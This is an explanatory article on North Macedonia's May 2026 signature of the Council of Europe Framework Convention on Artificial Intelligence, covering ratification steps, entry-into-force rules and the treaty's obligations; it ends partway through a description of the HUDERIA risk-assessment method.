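# North Macedonia's signature of the Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence

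## What did North Macedonia sign on 8 May 2026?

On 8 May 2026 North Macedonia signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), a Council of Europe treaty and the first binding international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union (EU). States that ratify the Convention undertake to keep activities involving AI systems consistent with the three principles named in its full title: human rights, democracy and the rule of law. North Macedonia has not ratified it. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, on 23 October 2026, so the Convention was not yet in force.

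Justice Minister Igor Filkov signed for the country in Skopje, the capital. According to the Council of Europe, its Secretary General, Alain Berset, opened the ceremony and Foreign Minister Timcho Mucunski attended. It was the second day of what the Macedonian news agency MIA, in *Mucunski* (2026), called Berset's first official visit to the country. MIA also reported that Filkov and Berset both signed, but in the Council of Europe's account only Filkov did. Only Filkov's signature matters, because the Council of Europe is not itself a signatory.

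Filkov described the signature mainly in terms of what citizens would gain. MIA's *North Macedonia signs CoE Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying that the country was "introducing clear guarantees" that the use of AI would respect human dignity, equality and non-discrimination. He added that citizens' privacy and data would be protected, and that people would have effective legal remedies if their rights were violated. He also said that "a thorough pre-ratification analysis" would follow, along with work to align national legislation with the treaty. Although he used the present tense, the guarantees are still a plan until that work produces new rules or confirms that the old ones suffice. He gave no date for finishing it. North Macedonia's Ministry of Justice, in *Macedonia has signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, added that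 civil society representatives would take part alongside institutions and experts.

The minister also welcomed the freedom the Convention gives states to fit their measures to their own legal and institutional systems. That freedom makes the treaty easier to carry out, but it also means the signed text does not specify which rules Macedonian citizens will eventually get.

Berset said at the ceremony that adoption was "only the beginning" and that "the next priority is ratification and implementation". He argued that AI was developing faster than democratic safeguards, and that the right answer was to make it responsible, not to resist it. In an interview that MIA (2026) published the next day, he called the signature "a very strong signal" and a strong commitment, and gave AI-made disinformation as an example of a threat to democratic values. He then returned to implementation as the open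 question. President Gordana Siljanovska-Davkova had welcomed the signing on 7 May, the day before it took place. According to the President of North Macedonia's press release, *Siljanovska-Davkova meets with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe* (2026), she said that it made the country one of the first signatories; nineteen others had signed by then.

### The Council of Europe and the steps of a treaty

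The Council of Europe was founded in 1949. All its members have joined the European Convention on Human Rights, which is separate from the AI convention and much older. They have also accepted the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the human rights convention. Governments steer the organisation through its Committee of Ministers, and members of national parliaments sit in its Parliamentary Assembly. North Macedonia has been a member for more than 30 years and will take over the presidency of the Committee of Ministers in November 2027.

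The EU is a different body with 27 members, and North Macedonia is a candidate to join it. The EU can pass regulations, such as the 2024 AI Act, that apply in every member state without each state having to accept them. The Council of Europe drafts treaties, which bind only the states that choose to accept them.

A state becomes bound by the Convention in steps. By signing the finished text, a government signals that it intends to proceed towards ratification, but it takes on no duty to ratify. By ratifying, the state formally accepts the treaty's obligations. The treaty has legal effect for the states that have ratified it from the date it enters into force. To enter into force, the Convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members.

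No one had ratified the convention when Filkov signed it. The EU became the first to do so a week later, on 15 May, at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

### How the treaty came about

The idea goes back to May 2019, when the Committee of Ministers agreed on the need to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain. That September it set up a temporary body to do this, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI). More than 200 members, participants and observers met online from 15 to 17 December 2020 to discuss the resulting feasibility study, and CAHAI adopted it, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020).

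In the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), the committee considered several routes. One was to add a protocol on AI to the European Convention on Human Rights. This would have affirmed the rights at stake in the strongest possible way, but the committee thought a protocol was poorly suited to specific requirements, and the human rights court already had too many cases. Another was to update an existing treaty, such as the one on personal data, but the committee objected that data protection covers only part of what can go wrong with AI. It considered voluntary codes and ethical guidelines useful as a supplement, but thought they could not be enforced effectively.

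That left a new treaty, which could be an ordinary convention or a framework convention. Both bind the states that ratify them. An ordinary convention typically creates concrete rights and obligations, while a framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves each state much choice in how to carry them out. The committee said that ratifying a framework convention would not by itself allow a person or a company to invoke certain rights, and that the state would also have to legislate. This bears directly on Filkov's promise of guarantees.

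The committee had three worries about a detailed treaty:

- It might be premature to write detailed legal obligations for AI at all.
- States might refuse to sign a rigid text, or sign it and never carry it out.
- If many states did accept rigid rules, the rules could hold back research and useful technology, some of which might save lives.

The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, presents these as the three advantages of the framework form. The committee left open whether to use a framework or an ordinary convention. It noted that concrete rules would give states and companies legal certainty and protect individuals strongly, and that an ordinary convention could address the same concerns if its drafters kept the wording general. It also noted that a framework convention would let states agree on principles first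 and add detailed protocols later, but that these layers might make the whole harder to comply with.

The negotiators chose a framework convention. In the preamble (Council of Europe, 2024), they recognised its "framework character" and added that further instruments might supplement it on specific issues. Experience since then only partly supports the argument about willingness. The Convention gained twenty signatories in the first twenty months, including states from outside Europe, but none had ratified it by the time North Macedonia signed. A flexible text may make signing easy without doing much to speed up ratification.

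A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in 2022 to draft and negotiate the treaty. According to the Council of Europe's overview of the treaty, all 46 member states took part, as did the EU and the organisation's observers: Canada, Japan, Mexico, the Holy See and the United States. Australia, Argentina, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay also joined the talks, as did 68 representatives from civil society, universities and industry.

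The committee held ten plenary sessions between spring 2022 and March 2024. The negotiations are hard to reconstruct. Stoyanova reports that the public documents from the plenaries don't show individual states' positions, and that the smaller drafting group met in confidence. The committee did publish four drafts. After comparing the available documents, Stoyanova concludes that the negotiators lowered the concrete level of protection, especially by deciding to regulate private actors only indirectly.

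The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024, according to a notice from the Council of Europe's Treaty Office. It opened for signature in Vilnius, Lithuania, on 5 September 2024 and gained ten signatories that day, including the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU.

### What counts as an AI system

Under Article 2 of the Convention, an AI system is a "machine-based system" that "infers" from its input how to produce an output, whether or not anyone has spelled out its objectives. The article's examples of outputs are content, decisions, predictions and recommendations, and an output must be able to affect physical or virtual surroundings. The article also states that systems differ in how autonomous they are and how far they adapt after deployment.

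Whether a program meets the definition depends mainly on the word "infers". A town hall program that multiplies a building's floor area by a fixed rate to produce a tax bill most likely falls outside the definition, because it follows a formula that an official wrote down. A welfare office program that has learned from old case files which claims to flag for inspection falls inside, because it works out a recommendation from the data it receives and an official may act on that recommendation. A chatbot that drafts replies to citizens also falls inside, because content is one of the listed outputs.

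The drafters had reason to keep the wording broad. In the 2020 study, the Council of Europe's committee had warned that a technically precise definition could soon be obsolete, while a vague one would leave states to apply the treaty unevenly. It recommended a simplified definition that did not depend on any particular technique. Article 2 is close to that advice and covers today's chatbots without naming them. Stoyanova points out that it also aligns with the definition in Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act. A lawyer comparing Macedonian law with both texts can therefore start from much the same idea of what an AI system is.

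The Convention applies to activities throughout the "lifecycle" of AI systems, from design and development through use to decommissioning. The Council of Europe describes the treaty as technology-neutral for this reason. Its obligations concern what people do with AI systems and how this affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and do not prescribe how to build a model.

### In what sense it is the first

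Nearly every announcement about the Convention calls it the first of its kind. This is true if it means the first binding treaty between states about AI as such. Each of those qualifiers excludes something that came earlier or at about the same time.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy states, had issued a recommendation on AI in 2019, but it is not binding. The EU's AI Act is binding and, unlike the Convention, already in force, but countries outside the EU cannot join it by signing. Older binding treaties also covered some uses of AI. The Council of Europe adopted a convention on the automatic processing of personal data in 1981, and its modernised version already contains principles on transparency, accountability and automated decisions. But that convention applies only to personal data, and an AI system can do harm without processing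 any.

The convention is called "binding" because it creates obligations under international law for states that ratify it, once it is in force. It did not bind North Macedonia when Filkov signed it on 8 May 2026, or at any time up to the October treaty record.

### The 20th signatory or the 46th country

Reports of the ceremony differ on the number of signatories. The Council of Europe (2026) said that North Macedonia's signature brought the total to 20, while MIA reported that Berset said the country was the 46th to join.

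Armenia's signature in January 2026 brought the number of signatories to 19, according to the Council of Europe (2026), so North Macedonia's made it 20. The dated entries in the Dutch Treaty Database give the same total for 8 May. This count treats the EU as one signatory, as the Council of Europe did when it called Montenegro the 11th, after ten that included the EU.

The figure of 46 probably comes from counting the EU's members individually. The 20 signatories are the EU and 19 states, including North Macedonia, and replacing the EU with its 27 members gives 46. None of those 27 had signed in its own name, so "join" would have to mean something like "become covered by the treaty through the EU". No source confirms this explanation, and a reporter could instead have confused the figure with the Council of Europe's own membership, which is also 46. Berset used that number several times in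 his interview with MIA, which paraphrased his remark about the 46th country rather than quoting it.

The treaty had 20 signatures until 15 June 2026, when Albania signed and brought the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026).

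## What does a signature commit the country to, and when would the treaty bind it?

By signing, North Macedonia took on only one legal duty, which is not to do anything that would defeat the Convention's object and purpose. It does not have to carry out any of the Convention's articles until the Assembly (the country's parliament) passes a ratification law, the state deposits its ratification in Strasbourg, and enough other signatories have also ratified.

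### The duty not to defeat the treaty

The duty comes from Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets rules for how states make and apply treaties. A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. Lawyers call this the interim obligation. It applies even to states that never joined the Vienna Convention, because it is also customary international law (Rydberg 2024, *Deciphering Interim Obligations Under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*).

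"Defeat" is a high bar, though nobody has defined it exactly. According to Rydberg, a signatory need not comply with the treaty's substantive provisions. The standard examples involve one state promising another something specific. In 1935 the Harvard Research Group, which was drafting its own rules on treaties, described cases in which such a promise loses its value before it takes effect. In one, a state signs a treaty giving up a piece of territory and then, before ratifying, hands part of it to someone else. In another, a state agrees to demilitarise a border zone but increases its armaments there while ratification is pending.

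The AI convention does not fit this pattern well, because its purpose is the broad one stated in its title. It involves no territory that a signatory could give away before ratifying, and a signatory can usually repeal a bad law before then. Gragl and Fitzmaurice (2019) discuss this difficulty in *The Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention*. They observe that Article 18 seems to focus on treaties between two states, but argue that limiting it to those would go against its drafters' intent. That leaves open what it means to "defeat" the purpose of a treaty that sets general standards.

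There are at least two suggestions for how to judge whether a signatory has broken its duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose before it enters into force. Klabbers, in *How to Defeat a Treaty's Object and Purpose Pending Entry into Force* (2001), finds all the existing tests inadequate and proposes a test of "manifest intent", based on whether a state's conduct plainly shows that it means to undermine the treaty. Klabbers thinks this test suits standard-setting treaties better. Jonas and Saunders, in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty*, start from the duty's purpose, which in their view is to preserve the situation at the time of signature so that national legislatures can review the treaty properly.

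On either view, North Macedonia can do nearly everything it could do before 8 May 2026. It does not have to set up a body to oversee compliance or require testing of AI systems before their first use. A ministry can, without first assessing the risks to human rights, buy software that flags welfare claims for inspection. The Assembly could pass an AI law that falls short of the Convention in places and correct it before ratifying.

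A law that ordered public bodies to use AI to censor government critics, and barred those critics from complaining to any court, would come much closer to a breach. It would be plainly hostile to the treaty's aims, which is the criterion in Klabbers's test. But it would almost certainly also violate the European Convention on Human Rights, which already binds the country, so Article 18 would add little.

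Rydberg quotes a stricter view, that signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to observe most of its basic prohibitions, including those on developing and using the weapons, before it entered into force. Even if that view is right, it would add little to North Macedonia's obligations, because the AI convention does not itself ban any use of AI. Article 16 requires each Party only to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

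Enforcement is also weak. According to Rydberg, no court or tribunal has ever found a violation of Article 18. Institutions still cite it in political disputes. In 2010 the European Parliament asked for a two-week suspension of a financial data agreement that the EU and the United States were already applying provisionally. The Council of the EU replied that its signature made suspension impossible, though Rydberg doubts that a suspension would have defeated the agreement. Macedonian campaigners could cite Article 18 against a bill in the same way, but their argument would have more political than legal force.

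The duty could last a long time. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea entered into force twelve years after states adopted it in 1982, and the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests had still not entered into force after 28 years. Article 18 sets no time limit for a state that has signed but not ratified. Once a state has ratified, the duty continues until the treaty enters into force, provided that this "is not unduly delayed". A government can end the duty by announcing that it will not join. Russia declared in 2018 that it no longer wanted to be considered a signatory of the Energy Charter Treaty, which it had signed in 1994.

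States sometimes agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The AI convention has no clause for this, so the negotiating states would have to agree to it separately.

### From signature to ratification

A unit in North Macedonia's Ministry of Justice prepares ratification proposals in the ministry's fields, along with a preliminary analysis of Macedonian law, according to the ministry's *International legal instruments*. The pre-ratification analysis that Filkov promised therefore looks like the ministry's normal first step.

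According to the same page, the ministry does not amend domestic laws "at all costs" when a treaty conflicts with them. Where possible, it uses reservations and declarations to protect established features of the legal system. A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or changes the effect of part of a treaty for itself. Article 34 of the AI convention permits only one reservation, for federal states, and North Macedonia is not a federation. If the analysis finds a conflict, the government will therefore have to change the law or find a way to carry out the conflicting treaty article within existing law. It also has to make a private-sector declaration, stating how it will deal with AI risks from companies. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's change log, North Macedonia signed without one, so the declaration is due with the ratification.

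The Law on the Conclusion, Ratification and Implementation of International Treaties (1998) sets out what happens next, and the constitution and the Convention supply the last steps:

1. The ministry responsible for the subject sends the signed text to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, with a proposal to start ratification and an explanation. It has 30 days from signature.
2. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs submits a proposal for a ratification law to the government.
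3. The government submits the proposal to the Assembly.
4. The Assembly votes on the ratification law.
5. The President of the Republic and the president of the Assembly sign the promulgation, which declares the law.
6. The state deposits its instrument of ratification, the formal document of consent, with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe.

The 30 days, counted from 8 May, ended on 7 June 2026. That deadline is hard to reconcile with the thorough analysis Filkov promised. The law as adopted in 1998 sets no penalty for missing it, so a delay would not stop the ratification.

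Article 68 of the constitution gives the Assembly the power to ratify treaties. Under the general voting rule in Article 69, as printed in the University of Bern's *Macedonia > Constitution*, more than half of all members must attend, and the votes in favour must come from a majority of those present and at least a third of the full membership. In an Assembly of 120, this means at least 61 members present and 40 votes in favour. Some decisions have stricter requirements, such as a two-thirds majority and a referendum to enter a union with other states, but the AI convention creates no such union.

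The President can refuse to sign the promulgation, and the Assembly then reconsiders the law. If a majority of all its members adopts it again, the President must sign. A refusal seems unlikely, since President Siljanovska-Davkova welcomed the signing of the convention.

Under the 1998 law, the ratification law may not only approve the text but also name the body responsible for the treaty, or authorise the government to issue more detailed rules for carrying it out. Both could be useful for a framework convention. A ratification law that did neither would still be valid, but citizens would learn little from it about who was responsible.

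There are no known public reports since May 2026 of a completed analysis, a government proposal or a vote in the Assembly. Officials may have done preparatory work without announcing it.

The process can take many years. States adopted another Council of Europe treaty, the Convention on Access to Official Documents (the Tromsø Convention), in June 2009. North Macedonia's Assembly passed the law ratifying it fifteen years later, on 13 August 2024, according to the Council of Europe (2024), which called the country the 16th to endorse it. But one case predicts very little, because the time a ratification takes depends on who is in government, how much law has to change and whether anyone in power is pushing for it. All of these could be different for the AI convention.

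The Tromsø announcement also used the word "ratifies" loosely, as people often do, by applying it to the Assembly's vote. Under the AI convention, after a vote in Skopje, the state would still have to deposit its instrument of ratification in Strasbourg before the countdown to entry into force could start.

### The treaty's rank in Macedonian law

Once ratified, the Convention would rank above ordinary legislation. Article 118 of the constitution (Constitute Project, *North Macedonia (Republic of) 1991 (rev. 2019)*, 2019) makes ratified international agreements part of domestic law and provides that they "cannot be changed by law". Under Article 98, courts decide cases on the basis of the constitution, laws and ratified agreements. Sinani and Mehmet, in *International Legal Norms in Macedonia's Domestic Law*, conclude that such treaties outrank every legal act except the constitution.

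It is less settled whether the Constitutional Court can review a treaty after the country has concluded it. *Macedonian Constitutional Court and Ratified International Agreements* (Karakamisheva-Jovanovska and Saveski, 2022) counts ratified treaties as part of national law, all of which must conform to the constitution. But Article 110 of the constitution, which lists the court's powers, covers laws and "other regulations" without naming treaties.

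With a high rank, the Convention should prevail in court over any later law that contradicted it. This protection would be limited, because most of the Convention's articles only require the state to "adopt or maintain" measures, and a judge can set aside a conflicting law much more easily than make up for one that the Assembly never passed. Someone who lost a benefit because of an AI system's recommendation could cite the Convention before a Macedonian judge, but would probably still need a national law setting out where to complain and what information the office had to hand over.

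### The date of entry into force

Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before the Convention can enter into force. The Convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends.

If the last consent needed arrives on 10 March 2027, the three months end on 10 June, and the Convention enters into force on 1 July 2027 for the first group of signatories to ratify. Even if North Macedonia had deposited its ratification in January, the Convention would not bind it until 1 July.

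For a signatory that ratifies after the conditions are met, the Convention enters into force on a date calculated in the same way from that signatory's own deposit, even if the Convention is not yet in force for the first group. The dates below all assume that the last consent needed arrived on 10 March 2027.

| North Macedonia deposits its ratification on | Three months end on | The Convention binds it from |
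|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2027 | Counted from 10 March: 10 June 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| 10 May 2027 | 10 August 2027 | 1 September 2027 |
| 20 September 2027 | 20 December 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

Because the treaty binds a late ratifier only from the start of a month, depositing its ratification one day later can delay that date by a month. A country that deposits on 31 March is bound from 1 July, but one that deposits on 1 April is bound from 1 August.

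In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed only the EU's ratification, so the Convention still lacked four of the five it needs to enter into force. If all four arrived in December 2026, and at least three came from Council of Europe members, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027 at the earliest.

If North Macedonia ratified the convention, it could still withdraw at any time under Article 35 by notifying the Secretary General. The withdrawal would take effect on the first day of the month following a three-month period after the Secretary General received the notice. If the notice arrived on 10 March 2028, for example, the country would remain bound until 1 July 2028.

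### Why the EU cannot bring the treaty into force for its members

The EU's ratification of 15 May 2026 counts towards the five ratifications required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have also signed without being members. Even if all five ratified, the Convention would not enter into force until three member states had done so.

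All 27 EU countries are members of the Council of Europe and the Convention is open to them under Article 30, so any of them could in principle supply one of the three ratifications required from member states. Article 27 includes a rule for "Parties which are members of the European Union", under which they apply EU rules in their relations with one another. The drafters evidently thought that EU countries might join in their own names.

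So far the EU has acted for its member states. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signing* (2024) called for the Convention to be signed on behalf of the Union. The later proposal to ratify, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025), would have the Convention carried out in the Union "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law. When it ratified, the EU declared that the Convention would apply, within the limits of the Union's powers, to the territories where the EU treaties apply.

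None of this expressly forbids an EU country from joining. Whether it may join depends on whether EU law gives the power to conclude the agreement to the Union alone, in which case member countries cannot conclude it on their own, or lets them share that power and join alongside the Union. The proposed rule on carrying out the Convention does not settle whether the power is exclusive or shared, but it would leave an EU country with little reason to ratify separately.

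If the EU countries do stay out, the three ratifications required from Council of Europe members have to come from the other 19. Fifteen of those, including North Macedonia, had signed by October 2026. North Macedonia's ratification could count towards the three, which one by the United States or Japan could not, so it matters more than the country's size would suggest. Once both conditions for entry into force are met, however, a Macedonian ratification would no longer affect when the Convention enters into force for other countries.

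## What would the treaty require the state to do?

Once bound by the Convention, North Macedonia would need measures to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It would also need a way to identify and reduce the risks of AI systems before and during their use. These duties are in Articles 4 to 13 and 16 to 20. Most of them let the state choose how to comply, and it could meet many of them with existing laws. Article 16, on risk management, is the most detailed.

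Many of the Convention's articles are only a sentence long. The Council of Europe (2024) published an explanatory report alongside the Convention that comments on each article. The report is the best public evidence of what the drafters intended, but it is not an authoritative interpretation of the Convention.

### Relying on existing laws

Under Article 1(2), each Party (a state or the EU, once the Convention is in force for it) must "adopt or maintain" appropriate measures to carry out the Convention. The phrase recurs in many of the duties that follow. "Maintain" refers to keeping existing measures, and the explanatory report states that these can be as sufficient as new ones. A general law against discrimination could count towards the duty on equality even if its drafters never considered AI.

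The measures can be laws, but the drafters also accept guidance, circulars, internal procedures, court rulings and agreements with industry. This makes the Convention easier to carry out, but a minister can withdraw a circular far more easily than the Assembly can repeal a law, and a citizen may not be able to rely on a circular in court.

The drafters, however, expect each Party to assess the risks of AI in a given setting before deciding whether its existing measures can deal with them. Article 1(2) also requires measures to be "graduated and differentiated", which means stricter where harm would be more severe or more likely. Rules that worked for paper files may be too weak for software that scores every benefit claimant in the country. The pre-ratification analysis that Filkov promised would be a good place to examine this.

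The Convention is meant to have Parties apply the human rights they already recognise to artificial intelligence, which can make violations hard to notice or prove. It is not meant to create new rights, so it adds mostly procedures, such as assessing a system's risks, testing it and keeping records.

### How strong the wording is

The verbs range from firm duties to something close to an invitation.

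| Wording in the Convention | Where it appears | What it demands of the state |
|---|---|---|
| "measures to ensure" | Articles 4, 8, 9 and 11 (human rights, transparency, accountability, privacy) | Measures capable of achieving the result |
| "with a view to ensuring", "aimed at overcoming" | Article 10 (equality) | Measures directed at the result |
| "measures that seek to ensure" | Articles 5(1) and 16(3) (democratic institutions, harmful effects of AI) | A genuine effort, which may fail |
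| "shall take, as appropriate, measures to promote" | Article 12 (reliability) | Encouragement, in a form the state chooses |
| "shall assess the need for" | Article 16(4) (bans and moratoriums) | An assessment, with no fixed outcome |
| "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" | Article 13 (controlled test environments) | Nothing strictly binding |

The strongest wording, a plain "shall ensure", appears in Article 15 but in none of the articles in the table. Article 15 requires the state to ensure that people have procedural safeguards when an AI system significantly affects their rights, while Article 11 requires it to have measures to ensure that privacy is protected. If an AI tool in a public hospital leaked patient records, the state could argue that it had still met Article 11, provided that the law prohibited such leaks and an authority with real powers supervised the hospital. It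 could hardly argue this if no rule or authority covered the tool.

The phrase "seek to ensure" in Article 5 is weaker still. If someone circulated a convincing fake recording of a candidate two days before an election, the damage to the vote would not in itself put the state in breach. A breach would depend on whether the state had made a serious attempt to prevent or counter such interference.

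This ranking is based on the ordinary meaning of the words. The drafters did not rank the verbs, and because the Convention is not in force, no Party's conduct yet shows how the wording applies in practice. The weaker verbs do not reduce a state's duties from other sources. Article 21 preserves existing human rights obligations, and the drafters describe the duty to bring domestic law into line with those obligations as one "of result". North Macedonia could not defend a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights by citing a weaker verb in the AI convention.

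### Human rights and democratic processes

Article 4 requires the state to take measures to ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with the human rights obligations in international law and in its own law. According to the explanatory report, this means reviewing existing rights, rules and institutions and checking that they still work as AI develops. A state cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to meet its international obligations.

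Article 5 covers democracy and the rule of law. Under its first paragraph, the state must seek to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers, judicial independence and access to justice. The second paragraph covers people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. The drafters mention possible measures such as cybersecurity against foreign interference in elections and action against false information.

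When Berset visited Skopje, he gave AI-made disinformation as an example of a threat. Article 5 addresses it most directly, but is one of the treaty's more weakly worded articles. The caution is reasonable, because a government with a firm duty to keep public debate free of falsehoods might use that duty against its critics. The drafters note that Article 5 does not change existing standards on freedom of expression, including those on political advertising.

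### The principles for AI systems

Articles 7 to 13 set out the Convention's principles, which Article 6 requires each Party to implement in a way that suits its legal system. The drafters kept the principles general so that they could apply to uses of AI that nobody had yet thought of.

Article 7 requires the state to take measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. The drafters thought AI should not reduce people to data points or weaken their ability to make their own choices. They were particularly concerned about AI systems that imitate or manipulate people, and they warned against presenting AI systems as human in ways that interfere with human dignity.

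**Transparency.** Article 8 requires measures to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risk. The drafters distinguish explainability, the ability to give understandable reasons for a system's output, from interpretability, the extent to which people can understand how the system produces it. A list of the factors a system uses may sometimes be enough. The drafters concede that even a system's designers often cannot trace the exact path to a particular output, and that the state has to balance openness against privacy, trade secrets and national security. What counts as "adequate" could therefore differ considerably between countries.

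The same article covers identifying AI-generated content, for example with labels or watermarks (recognisable signatures embedded in the output). The drafters make these methods conditional on being available and proven effective, so the article does not require a label on every AI-generated picture.

**Oversight** can include audits, certification, technical standards, supervision by a data protection authority and human review. The drafters also suggest protecting employees who report misconduct. This general principle is separate from the duty in Article 26 to have a body that oversees compliance with the Convention.

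**Accountability.** Article 9 requires the state to have measures ensuring that someone answers for harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law. These could include civil or criminal liability and administrative procedures for contesting a decision. The drafters want decisions to be traceable to specific people or organisations. Without clear rules, an official and a software supplier could each blame the other for a wrong decision.

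**Equality.** Article 10(1) refers to the equality and anti-discrimination rules that already apply to the state. Under Article 10(2), each Party also undertakes to have measures "aimed at overcoming inequalities". The drafters explain that Parties should address structural and historical inequalities as well as forbid treating a person worse without an objective and reasonable justification. But they tie this duty to each Party's existing human rights obligations, because countries disagree about how far such measures may go.

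The explanatory report also describes how bias gets into AI systems. Developers may hold stereotypes, or the training data may represent some groups badly. Bias can also appear after launch, when people use a fair system in an unfair setting. Officials may trust the output so much that they stop questioning it, which is known as automation bias. Checking only the training data would not reveal the last two problems.

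**Privacy.** Article 11 requires measures to protect privacy and personal data, and effective safeguards for individuals. It does not prescribe any particular kind of regulation. The drafters expect data protection laws and their supervisory authorities to provide much of this protection, and name the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention as one of the relevant instruments.

Article 12 covers measures to promote reliable AI systems and trust in their outputs. These could include quality and security requirements. The drafters see a large role for technical standards and for schemes that verify whether developers follow them, and they want developers to treat safety and security as core requirements from the start.

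Article 13 encourages states to let developers test AI systems in controlled environments supervised by an authority, often called regulatory sandboxes. Developers can find problems before the public encounters them, and officials can learn about the technology before they write rules for it. Small companies may benefit most, since they often lack the staff to work out what the law requires. Regulators could also offer special guidance. The Convention does not require a state to do any of this, but a state that set up a sandbox would have to avoid harm to human rights within it.

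### Managing risks under Article 16

Article 16 requires each Party to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. It covers actual and possible effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under its second paragraph, the measures must have seven features:

1. They take account of the setting and purpose for which people will use the system.
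2. They take account of how severe and how likely the possible effects are.
3. Where appropriate, they consider the views of the people concerned, especially those whose rights the system may affect.
4. They apply again and again over the system's lifecycle.
5. They include monitoring for risks and harmful effects.
6. They include written records of the risks, the effects and the approach to managing them.
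7. Where appropriate, they require testing before first use and after significant changes.

Because of the first two, the same software may need little attention in one place and a great deal in another. A translation program that drafts museum labels can do little harm, but if a border authority uses it to translate asylum interviews, one wrong word may affect whether a person receives protection. The drafters also suggest considering how long an effect lasts and whether anyone can undo it. A state may also weigh the system's expected benefits.

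The third feature allows affected people to be heard but gives them no veto. According to the explanatory report, considering their perspective can involve outside technical experts and civil society groups, as far as practicable.

Repetition and monitoring are needed because an assessment goes out of date if the system, the people it deals with or the rules it has to apply change. The drafters call assessment at the beginning only a first step, though a critical one. Records allow later checks on what an authority knew and what it did about it, and they may include public reports of harm. Testing may involve giving independent auditors access to parts of the system.

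The words "where appropriate" apply only to the third and seventh features, consultation and testing, so a state has some room to decide which systems need them. Its framework must always provide for monitoring and records, but how demanding these are can vary with the risk.

The Convention lets each state decide who carries out the assessments. A state could sort uses of AI into risk categories by regulation, require the organisations that build or use the systems to assess them, or combine the two. It could limit detailed assessments to certain types of system and adjust the paperwork to what smaller companies can manage. The drafters say Article 16 is meant to provide a uniform approach to assessing risk, but they leave the methods to each Party, so two countries could both comply and still reach different conclusions about the same product.

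Article 16(3) would require the state to have measures that seek to ensure an adequate response once someone has found a harmful effect. Lessons from the harm should also inform how risks are managed. An assessment that correctly predicted a problem would not be enough if nobody acted on it.

#### Bans and moratoriums

Article 16(4) requires a Party to assess the need for a ban, a moratorium (a temporary halt) or another appropriate measure, but it does not require a ban. The Party itself decides which uses of AI are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and what to do about them. If North Macedonia examined facial recognition in public squares and concluded that strict limits were sufficient, it would have met this requirement, even if other countries had banned the practice. Its position would be much weaker if it had never considered the question.

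The convention's explanatory report says bans should be reserved for uses that a Party finds to pose an unacceptable risk, and suggests looking first at whether other measures could reduce that risk. It also recommends public consultation and a procedure for reviewing a ban, so that the Party can lift it if the risk falls or extend it to new practices.

The argument for not listing forbidden uses of AI is that the 46 European states and the other negotiators would have struggled to agree on a list, and that it would soon be out of date. The drawback is that the Convention guarantees people no more protection than human rights law already offers, even against the most intrusive uses.

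### Consultation, skills and vulnerable groups

Articles 17 to 20 cover how a state carries out its other duties under the treaty. Article 17 prohibits discrimination in doing so. A state could breach it, for example, by creating a right to an explanation but offering the explanation in a form that some groups could not use.

Article 18 requires each Party to take due account of the specific needs and vulnerabilities of children and people with disabilities. The drafters' concerns included the use of AI to facilitate the sexual abuse of children. As with Article 4, a Party cannot cite its domestic law to justify failing to meet this obligation.

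Under Article 19, the state must seek to ensure that important questions about AI are, "as appropriate", discussed publicly and put to consultation. The explanatory report suggests surveys, public hearings, expert panels and citizen juries, but leaves the topics and frequency to each Party. Involving civil society in preparing the ratification, as the ministry has promised, would fit this article well, but a single round of consultation beforehand would not cover questions that arise later.

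Article 20 requires the state to promote digital skills for the whole population. It singles out people who identify and manage AI risks, including, according to the drafters, judges, data protection authorities and ombudsmen. Much of Article 16 depends on these skills, because a risk assessment that a ministry orders will be of little use if none of its staff understands how the AI system might fail.

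### HUDERIA, a method for assessing AI systems

Article 16 describes what risk management must include but not how to do it. States can use HUDERIA, a method the Council of Europe developed for assessing how AI systems may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal for the method.

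The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) sets out four elements:

- **Context-based risk analysis (COBRA).** The people responsible for a system describe its purpose, its data and whom it may affect. They look for risk factors in the setting, the design and the planned use, then sort out which systems need closer study.
- **Stakeholder engagement.** They identify who stands to be harmed or has little influence over the system, and decide how to involve them.
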